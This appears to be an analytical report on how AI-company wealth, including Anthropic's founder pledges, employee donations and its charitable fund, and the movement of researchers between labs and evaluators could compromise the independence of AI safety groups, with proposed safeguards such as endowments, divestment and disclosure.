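Anthropic's founders have said they will give away 80% of their shares, worth $112bn at the offer price. In March, when investors valued Anthropic at $380bn, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* estimated the pledge at $37.8bn. *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) put it at nearly $80bn by October. The pledge tripled in value in eight months, though the founders had promised nothing more, and its value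 could fall just as fast.

Anthropic's founders are not legally bound to keep their giving pledges. The company's filing calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable" (Canelakes 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*). The founders have yet to settle the timing, amounts and recipients, according to *Anthropic Founders' $112 Billion Giving Pledge Isn't Legally Binding, Filings Show* (Faisal 2026).

The founders would keep control of the company even if they gave the shares away. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a special share, held by a company the founders own, that carries 50.1% of the vote on most matters and has no financial value. A founder could become the largest donor to the groups that examine Anthropic and still help run the company.

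Employees are another likely source of donations. Anthropic has about 5,300 employees, and many can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. The company adds up to three shares for each one an employee donates. Weinberg reported in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that the accounts Anthropic showed to prospective investors already included a non-cash expense for charitable giving.

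Anthropic is also setting up its own charitable fund. *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) commits 5% of the company's shares to it, and the board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises 50% above a set baseline. If Anthropic were worth $1tn at the baseline, the fund would start with $50bn. At $1.5tn, it could have 7%, or $105bn, more than double the starting amount. Anthropic owns the fund outright and has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving. The announcement mentions large donations to nonprofits as one possible use.

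| Holder | Known holding | Still unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's founders | About $142bn at $85 a share, with 80% promised to charity | Who will receive it, and when |
| Anthropic's employees | Shares that most can't sell or give until spring 2027 | How much they will donate |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | 846.8 million shares, about $74bn at $87.64 | Whether it will fund outside safety groups |
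| OpenAI Foundation | About 26% of OpenAI in October 2025 | The stake's present size and value |
| Moskovitz and Tuna | An early Anthropic stake, now in a nonprofit | Which nonprofit, and what it funds |
| Tallinn | Led Anthropic's 2021 funding round | How much he has kept |

### The $40bn projection

In September 2026 Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that AI wealth could add "$40-ish billion dollars a year" to American philanthropy. He said this would require Anthropic and OpenAI to both complete their planned listings and the new donors to spend 10% of their assets every year.

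The number comes from a model that Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe published in May. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports that Ransohoff added up the charitable assets of the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic's founders and Anthropic's employees, and reached about $370bn. Spending a tenth of that each year would come to $37bn, which Berger rounded up.

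Anthropic has now gone public, but the 10% spending rate looks optimistic. American private foundations have to pay out only about 5% a year, and spending at that rate would halve the projection to $18.5bn. Individuals who have made a revocable pledge don't have to pay out anything. The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1bn in 2026, and $1bn is less than 1% of what its stake was worth in 2025.

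Share prices matter just as much. In Ransohoff's model, donors would spend nearly $100bn a year if valuations doubled and they spent about 13.5% of their assets instead of 10%. If valuations fell by 80% and donors still spent 10%, the total would be $7.4bn.

Most of the money would go to other causes. Coefficient expected to give about $2bn in 2026 and had set aside roughly half of that for global health charities recommended by GiveWell, a charity evaluator. But AI safety is a small field, and even 2% of $37bn would be $740m a year, more than Manifund's total for all the specialist funders in 2025.

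### Would donors punish criticism?

A donor can punish a critic by not renewing a grant, without giving a reason. Holly Elmore runs PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development. She has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund it "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Transformer, which reported the accusation, discloses that Coefficient is its main funder.

The refusal is weak evidence of punishment, because Coefficient could have turned down a protest group for other reasons, such as doubting that protests work. The evidence would be stronger if Coefficient had dropped a grantee soon after the grantee attacked Anthropic, while renewing similar groups that had kept quiet.

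Tallinn's giving is evidence that groups funded by AI wealth can stay independent. In 2025 SFF, then giving away his money, recommended $1.6m for MIRI, which wants to halt the race to superintelligence. Tallinn also signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. A pause or a halt would presumably have reduced the value of his Anthropic shares.

*Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a newsletter article, reports that he is also the main funder of SaferAI, which rates AI companies on how they manage risk. SaferAI has downgraded Anthropic three times, but the article still objects to the arrangement because an Anthropic researcher advises SaferAI on its projects, including its rating method, and SaferAI publishes no conflict-of-interest policy. The objection is fair, because although the downgrades show that SaferAI is willing to criticize Anthropic, readers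 can't tell whether it would have been harsher with a different funder.

Tallinn may also be a poor guide to how Anthropic's employees will behave. He worried about AI long before Anthropic existed, and he doesn't work there. An employee may have most of their savings in the company and may take criticism of it as criticism of their own work. But a charity with 200 employee donors could annoy five of them without much harm. Anthropic's matching program weakens this protection a little, because a charity that loses a donor also loses the match. At the top rate, an employee who gives $100,000 in shares brings the charity $400,000.

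A founder would have far more leverage. Each founder's pledge is worth about $16bn at the offer price, so a founder who gave away 1% of it a year would distribute $160m. That is as much as Coefficient's entire award to Resolution and more than twice what SFF recommended in its main 2026 round.

The pledges add to this leverage because they are open-ended. A founder who has promised billions without naming recipients can reward or ignore any group in the field for years, so every group has a reason to stay on good terms with the founder. Once the founder hands over the money, they can no longer threaten to withhold it.

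### Would recipients censor themselves?

Groups may censor themselves even if every donor is tolerant. Suppose a policy group has drafted a report that recommends a legal limit on training larger models. Its director, who is due to meet three possible donors from Anthropic next month, suggests that the report "explore options" for a limit instead. The donors might have admired the original draft, but they never see it, and nobody outside the group knows that it changed.

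There is little direct evidence of how often groups soften reports to please donors. A group is unlikely to admit doing so, and its staff may not be sure themselves. METR has admitted leaving some things out of a report because it needed good relations with AI companies, but that concerned access, not donations.

In February 2026 Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages dangerous models. The policy recommends that AI companies have independent bodies review their safety claims, and requires the reviewers to have no financial interest in Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, then pointed out that many Anthropic employees belong to the AI safety community and "could be a major source of donations" to possible reviewers. A reviewer that owns no Anthropic shares may therefore still hope for a grant from a shareholder.

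In March, Transformer found that the Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and MIRI had published no policy on gifts from frontier lab employees. The groups may have internal rules, but readers cannot check how much of their income comes from such gifts.

A group with AI-linked donors also has an interest in the share price. A 1% fall in Anthropic's share price takes about $1.1bn off the founders' pledge, roughly twice what the specialist funders gave to AI safety in 2025. An ordinary evaluation would probably not move the price that much. A law that halted frontier training could move it a great deal, so a group that campaigns for one risks losing part of its future funding. MIRI and PauseAI US campaign for a halt anyway. The pressure falls mainly on undecided groups, and could make them more receptive to arguments for staying undecided.

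### What happens when AI shares fall?

Budgets can shrink even if donors welcome criticism and recipients speak freely. Take a group that spends $10m a year and has another $10m in reserves. Donors whose wealth is in AI shares provide $7m of its income, and other sources provide $3m. Then AI shares fall by 80%. If the donors go on giving the same fraction of what they own, their $7m becomes $1.4m:

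$1.4m + $3m = $4.4m

The group has lost 56% of its income and is short by $5.6m a year. Its reserves can cover that shortfall for about 1.8 years, though the actual time depends on what the donors do and how the group has invested its reserves.

| After the fall | Yearly income | Yearly gap | Reserves last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donors give the same fraction of their holdings | $4.4m | $5.6m | 21 months |
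| Donors stop giving | $3m | $7m | 17 months |
| Donors give the same fraction, and the group cuts spending by a quarter | $4.4m | $3.1m | 39 months |
| Donors base gifts on the average value of their holdings over three years | $8.1m, then $6.3m, then $4.4m | $1.9m, then $3.7m, then $5.6m | 33 months |
| Donors give the same fraction, but the group kept its reserves in AI shares | $4.4m | $5.6m | 4 months |

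The last row is an extreme case, but Epoch AI does keep some of its reserves in AI and semiconductor shares. Those shares would probably lose value just when Epoch's donors had less to give.

An 80% fall is severe but has a close precedent. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell 78% between March 2000 and October 2002, and took until 2015 to return to its peak. None of the groups in the table could wait that long for prices to recover.

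Technology shares had already fallen in 2022 when the FTX exchange collapsed that November. Coefficient, the obvious replacement for safety groups that lost FTX grants, temporarily paused most new commitments in its programs on AI and other catastrophic risks. A fall in AI shares would cause the same problem on a larger scale, because many groups would need new donors at once.

Charities funded by AI wealth are less likely than those funded by FTX to face demands to return money they have already received. FTX's bankruptcy managers tried to recover donations because the money had come from a fraud. Jeff Kaufman of the biosecurity group SecureBio told Transformer that nobody would have grounds to reclaim donations from shares that employees had earned legitimately, even if the whole industry failed. A charity could still lose its future income.

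TNW argues that money for checking AI companies would run out just as the case for checking them grew stronger. Whether the case would grow stronger depends on why the shares fell. If AI had stopped improving, there would be fewer new dangers to look for. But if the crash followed a serious accident, or if a price war had left the labs short of money and tempted them to skip safety work, the public would need evaluators more than before.

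### The critics' case

Some critics think ties to AI companies make safety groups too gentle. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argues that the effective altruism movement has grown too close to the companies and too willing to hand the future to AI, and that humanists should lead instead. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) criticizes the movement for increasingly funding its own members.

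Writers on the Effective Altruism Forum have described how groups funded by AI wealth could lose their independence even if every donor gives sincerely. The movement told its members that AI safety was important, and some of them joined AI companies and became rich. They now give to the groups that their friends and advisers respect, including groups that check those companies. The writers expect groups whose work the companies can use to receive more money than groups that want to stop the companies.

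Other critics say the same donors have made the public too frightened of AI. Fortune (2025) reported that David Sacks, then the Trump administration's AI adviser, said public distrust of AI was manufactured. He relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had counted more than $1bn that Moskovitz, Tallinn, the Ethereum founder Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried of FTX had spent on AI's existential risks. Weiss-Blatt's later map of the field's funding totals $2.9bn, but that figure includes both past grants and projections. Manifund expects AI safety funding in 2026 to be more than three times the 2025 figure, so a total that includes projections can be far larger than the amount spent.

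The Bull Moose Project, a political group, gave an even bigger figure, saying that a network around Coefficient had spent $5.9bn and publicly pledged another $37.8bn. *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, a blog post, called the New York Post's presentation of these numbers deceptive. The $37.8bn probably comes from Transformer's March estimate of the Anthropic founders' pledge to all causes, which was exactly the same amount. Treating it as money for AI campaigns assumes that the founders will give nothing to global health or animal welfare. Most of the $5.9bn must also have gone to other things, because the same report puts donations to candidates, political groups and AI safety organizations at $611m.

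The two camps describe opposite biases, but both could be partly right. Anthropic presents itself as the careful company in a dangerous industry, so its shareholders would benefit from research that made AI look frightening and Anthropic look responsible. The best test of safety groups' independence is therefore how they treat Anthropic.

Many people in the field are now openly hostile to Anthropic. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who co-founded a standards group, said in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". On the day of the listing, more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters to call for a ban on AI systems that build more powerful ones. On the Effective Altruism Forum itself, *What could be more topical on the EAF* discusses accusations that Anthropic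 tried to weaken safety laws in California, New York and Europe while claiming to support strong rules.

This shows that silence isn't universal, but it is weaker evidence about groups that depend on AI wealth. Protesters and forum writers don't need grants, and METR, which has criticized Anthropic's risk reports, refuses money from Anthropic employees. MIRI and SaferAI are better examples, since Tallinn has supported both and both oppose or criticize Anthropic's actions. But because they share an unusual donor, they can't show how the rest of the field would behave.

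Defenders also point out that people with AI wealth pay for efforts to regulate AI. Anthropic gave $20m to Public First Action, which backs candidates who favor AI safety rules, and by March Anthropic employees had given $401,250 to campaigns supporting four such politicians. By October, so much safety money was entering election races that Curi (2026) called it a flood in *AI safety money floods into political races*. This is evidence that donors with AI shares will accept some limits on the industry. But it doesn't show that they would pay for a campaign to stop Anthropic from training its next model, because a company can support rules that it already follows and its rivals don't.

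There should be better evidence in a few years, once employees can give freely. If groups that call for binding limits then grow much more slowly than groups whose tests the companies use, the forum writers were right about which groups get funded. That alone would not show that the money had changed what any group says.

### Which safeguards would help?

| Safeguard | What it helps with | What it leaves open |
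|---|---|---|
| Refusing gifts from labs and their staff | Pressure from people who work at the labs | Early investors, and money that arrives through other funds |
| Moving a donor's shares to a nonprofit | The donor's personal profit | Grants that still depend on the share price |
| Pooled funds | Punishment by one donor | A fall that hits every donor together |
| A cap on each donor | Reliance on one person | Many donors with the same shares |
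| Reserves | A temporary loss of income | A long slump |
| Selling donated shares at once | A fall after the gift arrives | Smaller gifts the following year |
| An endowment | All three risks, once the money has arrived | A board that no funder can discipline |

METR and the Astralis Foundation have the strictest policies on refusing money, but neither published policy covers early investors in a lab who never worked there. Astralis also runs a funding call with Macroscopic, one of Anthropic's early investors, so a grantee that deals with Astralis may still receive money from Anthropic shares. A stricter rule would have to take into account where each donor's wealth came from, and would exclude most of the largest funders in the field.

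Moskovitz and Tuna can't personally gain from the Anthropic shares they gave up. But if the undisclosed nonprofit uses the shares to fund AI safety, its grantees will still do better when Anthropic does better. Giving the shares to an unrelated charity, such as one that fights malaria, would break that connection, but safety groups would lose the money. Naming the nonprofit would at least let outsiders see which case applies.

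A cap on donations protects a group from a fall in AI share prices only if it limits the total amount of AI-linked money. A group could refuse to take more than 10% of its income from any one person and still receive 70% from ten Anthropic employees who give 7% each. No single employee could do it much harm, but an 80% fall in Anthropic's shares would cut its income by 56%, as in the earlier example. If the group instead limited all AI-linked money to 30% of its income, the same fall would cut its income by at most 24%. Pooled funds have the same weakness as caps on individual donors, because they can draw on many donors whose wealth all depends on a few companies.

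Selling donated shares early is the cheapest way for a charity to protect itself against a fall in their price. A charity that receives $1m in Anthropic shares and sells them that week has $1m to spend. If it holds them through an 80% fall, it has $200,000. Charities normally pay no tax on the gain, so they have no tax reason to wait, although by selling they give up any later rise.

Donors can sell early too, but the founders sold only about 1.4% of their shares in the listing, so nearly all of their pledge still depends on Anthropic's share price. Once the restrictions end, employees who can't sell yet will also be able to move shares into a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity that holds donations until the donor recommends where they should go. Anthropic works with providers such as Daffy. The gift is final, and the provider can sell the shares immediately, which protects the money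 from a crash. But the donor still chooses the recipients, so groups hoping for a grant have just as much reason to please the donor.

An endowment removes that reason. A group that spends 4% of its endowment each year needs $250m to support a $10m budget indefinitely, and no donor can take the money back because of a harsh report. The group has to invest carefully, since an ordinary index fund also holds a lot of technology shares. Its board could also become lazy or stubborn with no funder to complain. Few donors have been able to consider gifts of this size, but $5bn, less than 5% of what Anthropic's founders have promised to give away, would endow 20 such groups.

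## What happens when people move between labs and outside groups?

Labs can hire away a group's best researchers even if an endowment protects the group from its donors. They recruit from universities, funders and evaluators, and some of their own staff leave to work for those organizations. More people move to the labs than leave them, mostly because labs can offer shares and far more computing power.

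### How many people leave, and for how much?

In 2024, 65% of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada went into industry, down from 77% in 2022, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The 2024 share is 63% if the total includes graduates who were self-employed, unemployed or in some other situation. Companies hired 280 graduates in 2022 and 288 in 2024. Academic jobs rose from 79 to 145, which accounted for most of the growth in jobs.

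Stanford HAI argues that this challenges the story of an academic brain drain. It does for new graduates, though some of the academic jobs are temporary and the figures end before the hiring of 2025 and 2026. But news reports suggest that professors are leaving for AI companies. 爱范儿's *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026) repeats a rough count by The Atlantic of at least 80 current or former professors at four leading AI companies. 张's *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头* relays a list from The Information of professors who left in 2026. The list includes Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford and Bo Li of the University of Illinois, who had both studied how to test whether AI systems are trustworthy and who both joined Meta in July. Joey Gonzalez, a Berkeley professor, expects most of his colleagues who are on leave at labs to stay there.

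The best data on departures and pay come from *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026), which matched the publications of 42,000 AI researchers to US Census employment records. The share of university AI researchers leaving for industry each year rose from 2.2% at the start of the 2010s to 3.4% in the early 2020s. Among those under 40, it reached 6.6% in 2021. About 70% of those who left were still in industry five years later.

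The top 1% of AI researchers in industry earned $1.94m in 2021, compared with $392,000 for the top 1% in universities, both in 2015 dollars. The actual gap was probably wider, because the records leave out unexercised stock options and any later rise in the value of shares.

Salaries at safety nonprofits are much closer to those at the labs. The company that runs the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant process advertises engineering jobs at $250,000 to $350,000, according to Manifund. In 2025 Anthropic advertised some alignment research jobs at a little over $300,000. But Anthropic also gives its staff shares, and no charity can offer anything similar. The growth in its founders' pledge implies that shares worth $500,000 in March 2026 would have been worth about $1.5m at the November offer price.

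### What happens to their research and their students?

Akcigit and colleagues compared researchers who left universities for industry with similar researchers who moved between universities. Three years after the move, those who joined industry were publishing about 65% fewer papers a year than expected from the comparison, receiving more than six times as many patents (from a low starting point), and earning 63% more.

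Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, found something similar with different data. They followed about 150,000 computer scientists and compared those who joined six large technology companies with those who took tenure-track jobs. After five years, the company group's output had fallen by about 57% relative to the academics', with AI papers down 46% and other computer science papers down 65%. The researchers estimate that this results in about 1,050 fewer AI papers a year. They warn that this estimate could be too high if people publish more than usual while hoping for a company job.

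The six companies include Meta, Microsoft and Google's parent company but not OpenAI or Anthropic, so the results are only a rough guide to the newer labs. Those two may well publish even less of their staff's work, because they compete directly on methods.

The effect on quality is less clear. Miserocchi and colleagues found that people who joined the companies later published more highly cited AI papers but fewer highly cited papers in other areas. *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers*, which uses another database, found that researchers' work tends to become less novel and less influential after the move. As for topics, *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) cites studies that found AI research involving companies concentrates on fewer tasks and methods. Those studies compare papers, so they can't show whether researchers narrowed their interests after changing jobs.

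Students also lose out when AI professors leave. Gofman and Jin (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, identified 211 full or partial departures of AI professors from North American universities between 2004 and 2018. When a university lost one standard deviation more tenured AI professors four to six years before a class graduated, about 5% fewer of its graduates founded AI companies, and those companies raised about 20% less early funding. Departures one to three years before graduation had no clear effect, perhaps because those students had already learned from the professors. Gofman and Jin found no sign that the affected universities attracted weaker doctoral students. They measured startups, but students who never meet an expert in deep learning are presumably also less prepared to examine a lab's claims.

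The labs now also hire academics from outside computer science. *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* (Tiku, 2026) reported that Google and Anthropic had hired three leading economics professors since May to study AI's effect on jobs and inform decision-makers in government and business. Sarah Soule, the dean of Stanford's business school, is concerned that its professors will leave for AI jobs, according to The News International's *Stanford GSB dean admits 'I worry' about losing faculty to AI* (2026).

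In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, Frazier and the economist Bharat Chandar (2026) argue against joining the labs. People inside the labs use models that are months ahead of public ones, and if everyone who understands AI works there, too few experts will be left to help govern it. That early access also makes it hard to stay out. A labor economist who wants to know what next year's models will do to office jobs can learn more at Anthropic than at Stanford, but may have less freedom to publish the answer.

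### Who has moved?

| Person | From | To | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elizabeth Barnes | OpenAI | The project that became METR | 2022 |
| Miles Brundage | OpenAI | AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes AI auditing | Left in October 2024 |
| Holden Karnofsky | Open Philanthropy | Anthropic, after a period at a think tank | Early 2025 |
| Joe Carlsmith | Open Philanthropy | Anthropic | November 2025 |
| Geoffrey Irving | UK AI Security Institute | Resolution | June 2026 |
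| Jacob Tsimerman | University of Toronto | OpenAI | Announced in July 2026 |
| Michael Belinsky | Schmidt Sciences | OpenAI Foundation | By November 2026 |

In 2017 Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky co-founded and worked for, granted OpenAI $30m, and he joined OpenAI's board as part of the arrangement. Open Philanthropy disclosed at the time, on its page about the grant, that he shared a house with Dario Amodei, then a researcher at OpenAI, and was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The Amodeis later co-founded Anthropic, and Karnofsky married Daniela.

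At Anthropic, Karnofsky has helped set the rules for outside reviewers, many of whom get their money from the funder he helped create. He therefore knows the reviewers' strengths and weaknesses unusually well. This could lead to better rules or more comfortable ones, and the public record doesn't show which.

Belinsky moved between two funders, Schmidt Sciences and the OpenAI Foundation, but only the OpenAI Foundation controls a lab. Irving had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before he joined the British government's institute, so when he left for Resolution, the institute lost a leader with experience at two labs and in government, and Resolution gained him. Tsimerman, whose outside institute has Coefficient's support, announced his job in OpenAI's safety division minutes after winning the Fields Medal, and it is hard to say whether people like him count as outsiders.

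### Does the hope of a lab job soften an evaluator?

A researcher at an evaluation group might go easy on a lab because they want to work there or have friends who do. Someone who has left a lab may still own shares in it or have absorbed its view of which risks are serious. But a former insider also knows which logs exist, which internal tests the staff trust, and which questions will make managers uncomfortable. METR has said that labs' safety arguments increasingly depend on details of how they trained their models, which few people learn outside the labs. This knowledge goes out of date, so someone who left OpenAI in 2022 knows little about how it monitors agents today.

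Nobody has tested these effects on AI evaluators. Economists have studied regulators and rating agencies whose staff later join the industry, a pattern known as the revolving door, but their results conflict.

Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Han Xia (2016) studied credit analysts who left rating agencies for companies they had rated. They compared each analyst's ratings with another agency's ratings of the same companies. Before leaving, the analysts became more generous to their future employers, but not to the other companies they covered. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann (2018) found a similar pattern at the US patent office, where examiners have little choice over which applications they get. Examiners who later joined a law firm had granted that firm's clients roughly a tenth to a fifth more patents than their colleagues did. These examiners were also generous to other firms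 that might have hired them.

Ed deHaan and colleagues (2015) found the opposite at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices American financial markets. They traced the careers of 336 of its lawyers across 284 civil cases about misleading accounts. Lawyers who later joined firms that defend such cases had generally been tougher, for example in the damages they won, although those based in Washington showed some signs of leniency. Elisabeth Kempf (2020) found that investment banks tended to hire the more accurate analysts from Moody's, and that analysts there became more accurate when their chances of such a job improved.

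A plausible explanation is that people work harder when being tough or accurate shows their skill, and go easy when a favor to a prospective employer is valuable and hard to detect. AI evaluation includes both kinds of work. Breaking into a lab's monitoring system gives the lab a reason to hire the researcher, so the hope of a job probably improves that work. Judging whether a company's written argument about risk is good enough is closer to rating a bond or granting a patent. A slightly kinder verdict would please the company and be hard to prove wrong, whereas a bond rating is at least tested later, when the borrower repays or defaults.

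### Agreements not to criticize

A former employee can help an evaluator only if they are free to talk. Almost every lab employee signs a confidentiality agreement, which protects trade secrets. A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism, even when it is based on public facts.

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had required departing staff to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement or risk losing shares they had already earned. The agreement also barred them from mentioning it. Daniel Kokotajlo, now on Apollo Research's board, refused to sign, although he stood to lose about $1.7m in shares, most of his family's wealth. Altman apologized after the report. The company dropped the terms, released most former employees from them and said it had never taken back anyone's earned shares.

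Anthropic had a smaller version of the problem. In July 2024, co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that some past severance agreements had included non-disparagement terms. He said that people who had signed such agreements were free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce the terms against anyone raising safety concerns.

*为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司* (不懂经, 2026) draws on New York magazine's interviews with eight former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It still lists having to stay silent to keep earned shares among the pressures on people who leave. Some of the eight left years ago, so this may refer to the old terms. Others have spoken out quickly. Jacob Coxon joined Anthropic from OpenAI in May 2026, resigned four months later and publicly warned about both companies.

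These agreements distort the evidence about labs because outsiders can't tell whether a former employee is silent because the company paid for it or because they were satisfied. An evaluator can address this with fairly little effort by asking every recruit and interviewee from a lab whether they have signed one, and publishing how many say yes or won't answer.

### Should people who judge a lab's safety own its shares?

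When Carlsmith announced in November 2025 that he was leaving Open Philanthropy to work on Claude's character at Anthropic, critics asked online why he would accept shares. They said that someone in that job might conclude that a model was unsafe to train further or release, and shouldn't stand to lose a fortune by reporting it.

Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real. He decided to take the shares for now and perhaps give them up later, citing the good he could do by donating them and the freedom the money would give him and his family. He also doubted that a general rule would be simple, because paying safety staff less than other researchers would push talented people toward making models more powerful. Anthropic could avoid that by paying safety staff the same total in cash.

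Another Anthropic employee argued that his shares hardly biased him. He had pledged half of them to charity, and his colleagues planned to give far more to similar causes, so he would want Anthropic to succeed even if he owned none. He thought his friends, his status and his daily surroundings biased him much more. A critic answered that people don't notice everything that influences them.

The employee is probably right that selling his shares wouldn't make him neutral. But that is a weak reason to keep them, because a company can remove a financial interest by changing its pay policy, even though it can't remove friendships. It also follows from his argument that pledging shares to charity is only a partial remedy, since the causes he supports still depend on the share price.

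Anthropic bars its outside evaluators from owning its shares but still pays its own staff partly in shares. Its stock market listing makes a stricter rule for internal safety staff more practical. Once the restrictions on sales end in spring 2027, Anthropic could let those staff swap their shares for a broad index fund, at little cost to anyone.

### Which safeguards suit staff?

Divestment is the cleanest way to remove a conflict of interest created by shares. According to Manifund, the stated default of Coefficient and Good Ventures since October 2026 has been to donate their shares in AI companies to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that they have no financial interest in companies their policy grants could affect. An evaluator could ask recruits from labs to divest too, although shares in an unlisted company are often hard to sell.

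Recusal, which Apollo uses for staff with a financial interest, is harder for a small group. Suppose an evaluation group has twelve senior researchers, and four of them used to work at Anthropic or live with someone who works there. If all four recuse themselves from an assessment of Anthropic, the group loses a third of its senior people, including those who know best what to ask for. The group would do better to let the four suggest questions and explain documents, and leave the conclusions to the other eight.

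A waiting period before researchers could join a lab they had evaluated, like the year that some senior American bank examiners must wait, would weaken their hope of an immediate job there. California, where METR and several of the labs are based, refuses to enforce most contracts that stop people from changing employers, so an evaluator there couldn't impose such a rule by itself, but legislators could. An evaluator could instead copy the rule for American rating agencies, which must review an analyst's recent ratings of a company when that company hires the analyst. Whenever a staff member left for a lab, a second researcher could recheck that person's last year of work on the lab, and the evaluator could publish any changes. This wouldn't restrict anyone's career, and researchers who expected the check would have less reason to go easy on a lab.

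Disclosure would be even easier. An evaluator could list each author's former employers, current shareholdings and any job talks with a lab in the past year. Readers would still have to guess how much a tie mattered, but they could compare reports by authors with and without ties. Economists used the same kind of comparison to identify the credit analysts who gave generous ratings.

Better pay helps evaluators hire researchers and makes a lab's offer less tempting, but evaluators can't raise pay very far. Giving 40 researchers an extra $500,000 a year to make up for not having lab shares would cost $20m, more than twice METR's total spending in 2024. Labs' computing power is even harder to match, as Ai2 found when Microsoft hired much of its language model team.
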